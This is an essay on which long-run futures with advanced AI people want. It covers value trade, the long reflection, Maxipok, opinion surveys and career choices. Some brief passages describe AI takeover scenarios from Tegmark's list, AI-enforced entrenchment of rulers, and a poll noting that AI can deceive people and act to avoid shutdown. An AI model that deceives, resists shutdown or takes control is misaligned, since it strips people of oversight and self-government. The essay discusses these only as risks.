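People who never agree may still be able to trade, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future. *Stratified Utopia*, a forum essay, describes a simple form of it in which people with ordinary attachments get what is near in space and time, and people with more exotic aims get the distant galaxies and the far future. The author wants to go to parties and raise children but also to maximise total wellbeing, and thinks the two kinds of aim are nearly compatible.

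Suppose Ines wants Earth to keep its towns, forests and festivals, while Viktor wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible. If they split everything equally, Viktor loses half of what he wants and Ines gets ten billion galaxies that she doesn't care about. If she instead takes the Milky Way and he takes the rest, she gets everything she wants and he loses one part in 20 billion. Both sides could accept this deal, even if Ines's side far outnumbered Viktor's, because her side gives up nothing it wants.

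The arrangement works only if Ines doesn't mind Viktor turning distant galaxies into machines for producing bliss. It also fails when the two parties want conflicting things for the same nearby place. One person may think wild nature is full of unbearable suffering and want AIs to manage every forest on Earth, while another would hate living in a managed forest. Viktor might drop such a demand in exchange for more galaxies, since suffering on one planet is a tiny part of his total, but someone who cares only about Earth would not.

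Most of the difficulty comes from rivals with equally large ambitions. If Viktor wants as much bliss as possible and Wanda wants as much wisdom, neither will be satisfied with a small part of the universe. If they split it evenly, each gets half of what they want. They could do better by creating minds that are both blissful and wise. If each values such a mind at 80 per cent of their own ideal, both get 80 per cent. But two people who each want every galaxy filled with worshippers of their own god have no such compromise, even though their aims look more alike than Viktor's and Wanda's.

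Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess at how much this matters. Suppose one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values. Among people whose wants never run out, ten in a thousand might. These people could give people like Ines a little in exchange for their shares of the universe. That would raise the altruists' share about tenfold, but only to 1 per cent.

### Threats

Trade can also go wrong if some people make threats. If Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does, she could threaten to torment millions of them unless he hands over his galaxies. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish that Alice had never existed. Better technology would make such threats more believable, because the unbreakable contracts that help honest traders would also let Alice commit to carrying out her threat.

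A few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go to creating whatever the victims hate most, and the rest go to good things. If good and bad count equally, the future still keeps 98 per cent of its value. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, the total falls just below zero, which is worse than extinction. Cederborg gives a similar example, in which 1 per cent of people want a hell for everyone else. Laws already forbid blackmail, but it is hard to define exactly where a threat begins. Alice might say she was only planning to open a farm and would accept payment not to. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little on the subject because explaining how threats work could encourage people to make them.

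Someone involved in the bargaining must also hold the right values. If a handful of people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will care about conscious software or future generations. A majority might also ban something that a minority values above everything else, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

Since nobody knows what the best future looks like, MacAskill doesn't want anyone to commit to one now. He would aim first for viatopia, an intermediate state that he thinks would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and careful ways to make major decisions.

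The long reflection is one proposal for such a state. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters. It could then take its time to work out what kind of future to aim for, before doing anything irreversible. People could live ordinary lives while philosophers, churches and parliaments debated the question, as long as nobody settled it by force or by claiming other galaxies before the debate was over.

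MacAskill suggests that countries keep options open by agreeing to delay large claims on resources in space, perhaps under a treaty that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. The delay is meant to keep one country from turning a brief technical lead into permanent control. The Sun's total output is about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a country that claimed much of it could have far more energy than all the others. He also suggests putting an end date on any new world institution, so that it would need fresh agreement to continue.

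But someone would have to enforce the delay on every company and state throughout, because a single fleet that slipped away could claim thousands of stars. Hanson has criticised the long reflection on these grounds. He argues that holding back change for so long would take a powerful world government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill gives a good reason to fear this in his own essay on lock-in. He points out that once rulers have secured their power for a short time, they can always find a reason to secure it for a little longer, because they fear what their rivals would do with it. An end date would help while people could still make the rulers obey it, but the rulers could ignore it if AI systems did the policing and answered only to them.

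Somebody must also decide when the reflection is over. If a council decides, its members can stop as soon as their own side is ahead. If everyone must agree, one stubborn group can keep it going forever. A reader of Forethought's essay on viatopia suggested that it should never end and that people should treat every answer as provisional, even in the distant future. This would protect them from committing to a mistake that looks attractive. But some decisions can't stay open, because a society that keeps postponing the settlement of other galaxies has in effect chosen to leave them empty. Another reader asked whether a safe superintelligence would be better suited than humans to answering these questions. It might be, but people would have the same trouble checking its answer as with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

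The harm from delay depends on whose losses count. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe carries only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose about one part in five million. People alive today would lose much more. About 60 million people die every year, and if the pause also held back medicines, a single decade could see hundreds of millions of deaths among people whose lives AI might have extended. A pause that covered only space settlement would avoid most of this loss, if people could develop the medicines without the powerful AI that makes a pause seem necessary.

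Waiting may also make a bargain harder. Today Ines would happily give up the distant galaxies for a secure life on Earth. After a century of great wealth, she might have all she needs and want the galaxies too. People also don't yet know what they will believe after reflecting, which gives them a reason to accept fair rules now. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise both points, which together favour agreeing early on how to divide the universe and only later on what to do with it. But an early agreement about shares would itself be permanent, and people would have to make it before the reflection that was supposed to guide them.

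### The case for putting survival first

Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, that people who want to help humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule works well if nearly all surviving futures are about equally good. Even if they aren't, it has practical advantages. The United States and China can both promise not to destroy the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should guide it afterwards. People who survive with poor values may also improve them later, which extinction would make impossible.

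Following Maxipok can lead to bad choices when safety requires giving up freedom. Suppose a world government would remove a 3 per cent risk of extinction but permanently make every surviving future 10 per cent worse. The expected value of the future would fall from 97 per cent of its potential to 90, even though the government maximises the chance of survival. Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so one such case doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require showing that it often leads to bad choices and that another rule works better.

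Other critics accept that surviving futures differ greatly but doubt that anyone can influence which one happens. Most of what people did in the year 1000 has no effect today that they could have predicted, and the predictable effects of present efforts may fade too. MacAskill answers that history could settle, as a roulette ball does after bouncing unpredictably. Rulers have always died, lost control of their successors and faced inventions they didn't expect. AGI could give them institutions that enforce their wishes indefinitely, and perhaps very long lives. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

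This is a reasonable argument that permanent effects are possible, but people also have to know which changes would make the future better. An AI that enforces a constitution for a million years will have to interpret it in situations its drafters never imagined, and words like "person" or "harm" may come to mean something the drafters would not recognise. A clause included today might later have effects that its supporters did not want.

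MacAskill also argues that human extinction is less of a special case than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at about 50 per cent. If these successors were as good as humans, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75 per cent less than it first appears. This reduction applies only to the value of the distant future. Most people who want to prevent extinction do so because they and their children would die, and a successor species would not console them.

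### Can anyone measure a near-best future?

The figure of 10 per cent relies on Forethought's scale of gambles. On that scale, if the common-sense utopia is worth less than a tenth of the best feasible future, then a one-in-ten chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but conclude that the intuition is mistaken. They don't recommend taking such gambles, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives even for a better expected result. A reader could just as well keep the intuition and conclude that something is wrong with the theory, since few people are surer about the value of distant galaxies than about the value of a hundred billion happy lives.

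The same example also raises a problem for the formula. In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure to survive if it is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one. To a total utilitarian, the common-sense utopia confined to one solar system would be worth far less than that, so it would count as a failure to survive even though its inhabitants are alive and very happy. MacAskill supports his 80 per cent chance of survival with surveys mostly about extinction and similar disasters, which can't be used to estimate the chance of avoiding every future that a total utilitarian would consider nearly worthless.

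Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right must also decide how much is at stake according to each theory before combining them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two plans. The cautious one gives a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, with 5 per cent each for a near-best future and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The ambitious plan is far worse than extinction under one method of comparing the stakes, but much better than the cautious plan under another. They find the second method more plausible but avoid drawing strong conclusions from it.

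People can make many decisions without this scale. A legislator can decide whether a company may torment conscious software without knowing what fraction of the best feasible future is at stake. But she would need something like this scale to decide whether to spend the next year on that law or on preventing a pandemic.

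## Surveys: which futures people say they want

If the legislator can't work out how much of the best feasible future is at stake, she could at least ask her voters what kind of future they want. Several organisations have surveyed people about advanced AI, but they have mostly asked what people expect or fear, and much less often what they want.

### Tegmark's twelve futures

Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in August 2017 and invited everyone to take an accompanying online survey. He thinks people should decide what future they want instead of passively asking what will happen. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports on the first 14,866 people to respond. The survey asked when AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, whether respondents want superintelligence, and who should be in control if it arrives. It also asked whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious,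 what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Respondents then chose among the twelve futures in Tegmark's book, which Conn summarises briefly.

Humans stay in charge in three of the futures. They confine a superintelligence and put it to work (the "enslaved god"), set up a surveillance state that bans certain AI research ("1984"), or give up modern technology and live rather like the Amish ("reversion").

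In six of the futures, AI is in charge. Three of these, the benevolent dictator, the protector god and the gatekeeper, are the forms of benevolent control discussed earlier. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate. "Conquerors" get rid of humanity by a method people don't understand. "Descendants" also replace humanity, but so gently that people come to see them as worthy children.

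In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads (software copies of human minds) and superintelligences live together peacefully because of property rights. In the "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads live together without private property, and everyone receives an income. In the last future, "self-destruction", nobody is in charge because humanity wipes itself out by some other means before it can build a superintelligence.

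Tegmark published the answers as charts and gave no numbers in the text. The results describe only the people who chose to take part.

### Who chose to answer

Suppose 20 per cent of the public wants superintelligence, and these people are four times as likely as others to fill in a survey about it. The share of respondents who want it will then be

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 50%

With 14,866 respondents, the usual margin of error is less than one percentage point, so this result would look precise despite being wrong by 30 points. Collecting ten times as many answers wouldn't correct that error.

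*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2 per cent in 2023. The difference may partly reflect who attended, since people who go to a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most. But the organisers had also changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

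A self-selected sample can still show that a view exists and turn up reasons that nobody running the survey had thought of. If a few hundred people chose the zookeeper, for example, it would be worth asking them why. But the sample can't show how common their view is among people who never heard of the book.

### What one line leaves out

Even a random sample of humanity would have trouble choosing among the twelve futures, because a one-line description leaves out most of the drawbacks of living in each. Someone might pick the protector god because it makes people happy, without noticing that an AI in hiding has to let some disasters happen. It could not hold up a bursting dam, for example, without revealing itself. "Reversion" may appeal to a man who is tired of his phone, until he remembers that his daughter needs modern treatment for her asthma.

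People may also reject a future because they find it implausible. A respondent who likes everything about the egalitarian utopia may doubt that it could last, since the summary doesn't mention what would stop somebody from building a superintelligence and taking over. She might then choose the gatekeeper, which she likes less but finds more plausible.

Suppose 100 people choose between an egalitarian utopia and a gatekeeper future, and 60 pick the gatekeeper. If 25 of those 60 would prefer the utopia but doubt that it would come about or last, then 65 of the 100 prefer the utopia, and the survey result is the reverse of what the majority prefers. A better survey would include two questions about each future: how good it would be if it came about and lasted, and how likely that is. It would also describe both the best and the worst ordinary day in each future.

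### An American poll on superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, sponsored a survey with a much better sample, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Pollsters questioned 2,000 randomly selected US adults online between 29 September and 5 October and weighted the answers to match the national population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

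Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" works on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts at many tasks, such as research, medicine and corporate strategy. "Superhuman AI" far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks and can improve itself. In both descriptions, respondents read that supporters expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks. In the second, they also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only weeks or months, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

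Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That includes 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34 per cent who would accept it once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17 per cent said never and 40 per cent said not until it is safe. Only 5 per cent wanted either kind "as quickly as possible".

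The institute that sponsored the poll was not neutral. It released polling alongside an open letter urging AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The institute claimed in the headline of a press release that the poll shows Americans "Don't Want It" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is true of the 30 per cent, but the other 34 per cent want proof of safety first, and some of them may want superhuman AI very much.

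Respondents rated reasons for developing AI, which is the closest the poll comes to measuring which futures people want. Curing diseases was considered a good reason to develop expert-level AI by 83 per cent and a bad one by 8 per cent. Only 58 per cent considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 per cent a bad one. The comparison is loose because the two questions concern different kinds of AI, but it fits the earlier guess that the cures Amodei describes would be more popular than the longer lifespans. Sixty-six per cent considered abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason, somewhat more than for ending disease, aging, and death.

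Just as many, 66 per cent, called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. They didn't necessarily expect extinction, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could still call it a good reason. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 37 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI could end the human race.

On regulation, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Regulating AI like software was even more popular than the pause, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both heavy regulation and treating AI like software, which most countries regulate rather lightly. Answers like these show that people want somebody to control AI, but don't reliably show which law they would choose.

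Among people who scored high on a test of what AI can do, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. The institute presents this as a sign that informed people want tighter safeguards, but the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who follows news about AI's dangers would tend to score well. By another measure of knowledge, working in the field, informed people were less cautious. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, though they may also have more to gain from it.

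The poll also shows how far what people expect can differ from what they want. Two thirds of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and about the same share opposed developing it under current conditions. A poll that asked only about expectations might be misread as showing that the public has accepted superhuman AI.

### Polls that ask about hopes as well

Polls by organisations that aren't campaigning against superintelligence also find more worry than hope in the United States. In April 2025 Quinnipiac University found that 44 per cent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good, while 38 per cent thought the opposite. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that 17 per cent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026)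 on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. By September 2026, after a series of warnings from people in the industry, most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

People elsewhere seem more cheerful, at least about the AI they already use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. Anxiety rose too. The two findings are compatible, since a translator can enjoy using a program and still dread what its successor will do to her job. Opinions about today's products are therefore weak evidence of which long-run future people want.

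Some surveys collect reasons as well as percentages. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to answer questions. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 386 did so, and 251 of them also wrote replies in their own words. Their greatest worry was the loss of human agency, as AI quietly narrows what people see and choose. The hopeful ones imagined people and AI achieving far more together than either could alone, and one, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, expected it to be humanity's "finest moment". Anderson and Rainie describe the result as non-scientific, so the written replies are more useful than the percentages.

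When asked how people will feel about AI once it plays a much larger part in their lives, 33 per cent of these experts expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31 per cent expected the reverse, and 33 per cent expected equal amounts. The experts were predicting other people's feelings. Many also thought that most people would accept AI's influence passively, so an expert could predict widespread satisfaction and still consider it a disaster.

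### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The researchers then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction.

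About 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. According to DailyAI, 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Optimists and pessimists may therefore expect rather similar things.

Like estimates of Moorhouse and MacAskill's "Surviving", these answers combine forecasts with values, because each researcher decided what counted as good. The survey's separate question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" has a related problem, because someone who expected and welcomed a benevolent AI dictator might report a high chance of disempowerment without expecting anything terrible.

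AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people who had published in leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

The average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to give round numbers such as 5 or 10, so the median can double when a few of them move from one to the other. In the new survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been lower if a few more had been slightly less worried.

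The new survey also has a question closer to a preference, in which researchers chose the global pace of AI development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Of the researchers, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. If the same kinds of people answered both questions, at least one in seven researchers saw a 10 per cent or higher chance of catastrophe and still didn't favour slowing down. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that a slowdown wouldn't reduce it, but the percentages don't show which.

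Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. The difference between the two definitions doesn't obviously explain the 56-year gap. Open questions also give different results. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can consider existential risk serious and still worry more about fake videos, which 83 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents found substantially or extremely concerning.

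Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method. Only about one in ten people invited to the latest survey responded, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These biases could push the answers in different directions, so correcting for them isn't simple.

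Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity. About 49 per cent expected it to be good and 29 per cent bad, yet 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by nearly ten points even if the sample were random, but the mixture of hope and alarm resembles that in the much larger 2023 survey.

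### How bad would extinction be?

Experiments can show something that polls can't, which is whether people's judgements change when they are told more about the future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
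- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked A, in which no one dies, best and C, in which everyone dies, worst. Schubert and his colleagues then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. With eight billion people alive, B kills 6.4 billion, and C kills the other 1.6 billion too, which ends humanity's future. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will find the difference between A and B greater, while someone who thinks mainly about the lost future will find the difference between B and C greater and so consider extinction uniquely bad.

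Each participant read one randomly assigned version. One version replaced humans with zebras, another had the catastrophe leave people sterile instead of killing them, and a third asked people to remember the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction and lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

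| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The researchers deliberately recruited a self-selected fourth sample of only 71 people, through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, to learn how people who already cared about the subject would answer. The answers in this fourth sample hardly depended on the version, perhaps because these people were already thinking about a long and good future.

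Most other people seem to focus on the dead and injured unless something draws their attention elsewhere. When the victims are zebras instead of humans, the immediate deaths are less upsetting, and more people notice that a species has gone extinct. Scenarios involving sterility had a similar effect in Britain, but the difference in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

Participants' answers changed most when they were told the future would be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care about how good the future will be, not just whether there is one. People with no training in philosophy seem to follow the reasoning behind Moorhouse and MacAskill's formula, in which survival is worth more when the future is better.

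Some of the gap between 50 and 77 per cent may, however, come from two other differences between the versions. People given the reminder read only that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its population, whereas people given the utopia version read that it would recover, and also that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. A version that guaranteed recovery to a world no better than today's would help to separate these explanations.

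People in the utopia group only had to accept the promise for the sake of the question. They didn't have to believe it or picture a day in that world, which avoided the trouble readers have with detailed utopias. In another study, the same researchers asked 183 Americans how good they expected the future to be if humanity survived. On average, they expected it to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse.

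## 80,000 Hours and others: from views of the future to careers

In 2021 a LessWrong commenter who was deciding what to work on for the rest of their career asked for a novel, or even a short description, of a good future with AI. They wanted to study genetics but worried that AI would eventually do everything in that field, as in every other. While Schubert's participants cared more about survival after reading that the future would be wonderful, this commenter wanted to know how good it would be before choosing a job.

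One person replied that any story about three friends baking a cake would do, if the reader imagined that robots had made most of the ingredients. Another doubted that people with Aladdin's lamp would keep baking cakes, and would rather understand numbers as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. A third recommended Banks's Culture novels. Nobody said whether to study genetics, and a better picture of the future might not have settled the question. If AI does all the biology and the world is wonderful, a geneticist will have lost little by training for a job that disappeared. She needs to know more about the years before that, and about what her work could change.

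### A careers charity makes a bet

80,000 Hours, a charity named after the number of hours in a typical career, advises people who want to do a lot of good through their work. Since 2016 it had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem, while also covering many others. In 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its staff thought that AGI might be only years away, that few people were working on its dangers, and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were in place.

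The charity admits that this is a bet. It now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, so it expects other causes to become more neglected. It would welcome new groups that advise people on those causes, such as preventing nuclear war. It also doesn't think everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. If many people follow its advice, each additional person will matter less in AI safety and may matter more elsewhere.

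80,000 Hours has already pushed back the forecast behind its decision. Until January 2026 it wrote of AGI "by 2030". It then changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. A delay of a few years hardly undermines the decision, but it matters a great deal to somebody choosing between a one-year course and a doctorate.

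### Three years or thirty

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the charity, discussed that choice on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, when his book of career advice came out. He plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years. Each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and AGI might follow between 2028 and 2030. In a slower scenario, shortages of computer chips and other bottlenecks delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods become too expensive to push further, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

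Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter most. Todd replies that a student who has just started college might not graduate before an AGI arrived in 2029. He adds that after ten years of working her way up in government, she might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much.

Suppose a graduate has 1 unit of influence now and would have 10 after ten years of training and promotion. There is a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives before she is ready, and work done in that case counts three times as much because so few people are doing it. Her expected contributions are

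start now: 0.5 × 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

train first: 0.5 × 10 = 5

So she should train first unless she thinks the chance of an early AGI is above 75 per cent. A senior official who already has 10 units, and would have only 12 after another ten years, gets 20 by starting now and 6 by waiting. The graduate and the official can agree completely about the future and still be right to time their work differently. In real careers, training and influence can overlap, since a junior job in AI policy would give the graduate some of both.

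The best year to aim for is the one in which a person's rising ability, multiplied by the falling value of each person's help, is greatest. Todd describes it as the point where the two cross, which is not strictly right, but his advice still holds that most young people should plan for a scenario somewhat slower than the fastest, without assuming they have thirty years.

In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That is evidence for Todd's fastest scenario, but it doesn't prove that the graduate has only three years, because AI that speeds up its own development could still run short of chips.

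### Will AI do the job anyway?

Todd thinks 10 per cent unemployment could be quite likely because AI is improving so quickly, but he thinks technologists are too ready to assume that it will put most people out of work. He gives the example of American radiologists, who have become more numerous and earn around $500,000 a year even though AI reads images well. They spend only about a third of their time on images. If AI halved that time, each could see 20 per cent more patients, which may make hospitals want more radiologists.

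This doesn't guarantee that radiologists are safe. If AI can do 0.5 per cent of a job this year and improves eightfold annually, it can do 4 per cent next year, 32 per cent in two years, and all of it in three. People in the job would notice almost nothing for two years, so present employment figures are a poor guide to the job's future.

It may also matter enormously whether AI does every task or only nearly every task. Todd cites an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then crash if machines eventually do every task. If people keep even 1 per cent of the tasks, wages keep rising because everyone moves into the work that machines can't supply. Todd says he doesn't know which is more likely. People might keep that 1 per cent because customers want a human nanny or artist, or they might lose it because an economy without them makes better use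 of scarce energy.

Todd advises people to look for skills that AI finds hard to master fully, that become more useful as AI improves, and that other people can't learn quickly. It also helps if people would buy far more of what the skill produces at a lower price. Genetics meets these criteria fairly well. People want much more medicine than they can get, and if Amodei is right that experiments limit biology more than ideas do, someone who can run a laboratory may be worth more when AI supplies the ideas. The commenter's career might therefore become more valuable for some years before it became pointless. Todd wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to become a plumber instead, because the difference in pay is still large and may take a long time to disappear.

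### Helping humanity survive or improving what survives

People who consult 80,000 Hours want to stay employed, but they also want to know which job does the most good. Their answer to that depends on how good they expect the future to be.

Suppose humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving, and the future is worth V if it does and nothing if it doesn't. One job adds 0.001 to the chance of survival. Another doesn't change that chance but raises V by 0.0125. No single career would plausibly have such large effects, but the comparison is the same if both are a million times smaller. The survival job is worth 0.001 × V, and the improvement job is worth 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01.

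| Value of a surviving future (V) | Survival job | Improvement job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| −2 | −0.002 | 0.01 |

Someone who expects a very good future can work either on survival or on improving the future. Someone who expects a mediocre future should prefer to improve it, and someone who expects a future full of misery has even more reason to. Doubt about the quality of the future weakens the case for survival work but not the case for improving the future. This argument takes the product of survival and flourishing from the *Better Futures* essays and applies it to one person's choice of career.

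The result depends on measuring the improvement as a fixed amount. Suppose the second job instead makes the future 0.125 per cent better than it would have been. That improvement is still 0.0125 when V is 10, but only 0.0025 when V is 2, and the two jobs are then worth the same. A campaign for laws against tormenting conscious software might do a fixed amount of good however bad the rest of the future is. A project that makes every institution slightly wiser may do more good if the future is already going well.

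The calculation also assumes that both jobs are possible, although MacAskill and Trammell suspect that the value of the future is much harder to change than the chance of survival. It leaves out personal fit, too. When V is 2, someone five times better at safety research than the average applicant would do as much good there as an average person would in the improvement job.

The sum also contains no moral limits. Taken literally, a negative V means that anyone who prevents human extinction does harm. Hardly anyone would accept this as a reason to let eight billion people die, and it would be an appalling reason to kill them. A pessimist can avoid the conclusion by trying to raise V. Moral limits also apply to smaller choices, such as whether someone may help build a dangerous system because a worse person would otherwise have the job. 80,000 Hours warns that people in some roles, including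 roles at AI companies, can accidentally do a lot of harm.

### Safety research and MacAskill's wider list

Safety research suits people who think the future would be very good if humanity survives, and that misaligned AI might prevent that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at ">10%", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. (Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gives his figure as under 10 per cent, apparently by misreading the symbol.) He doesn't think present models could do it. But he says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, and he sees that as a reason to keep looking.

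MacAskill, who expects survival but a future far below the best, wants people to work on a wider range of causes. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a forum post of October 2025, he lists causes he thinks deserve attention alongside AI safety. They include the character that companies give their AIs, the welfare and legal rights of digital minds, AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, gradual disempowerment, the governance of space, and tools that help people reason and coordinate. Work on most of these is a way to raise V, and it needs lawyers, economists and historians more than programmers.

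Todd's advice has moved in the same direction, though he still ranks loss of control over AI first. He puts extreme concentration of power alongside it, and mentions AI sentience, space governance and gradual disempowerment as emerging problems. Many of the organisations he considers useful say they are short of managers and people who can write for the public. He gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in the philosophy of mind. She tried policy work because she couldn't see how philosophy would help anyone much, and later ran the AI policy team at a British think tank.

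### Building AI for its benefits

Amodei trained as a biologist and wanted to treat diseases that had affected his family. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than he could directly. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He therefore founded a company that would try to build it carefully, hoping that competitors would have to copy its precautions.

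He says this works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Job applicants may therefore have a little influence over companies they never join.

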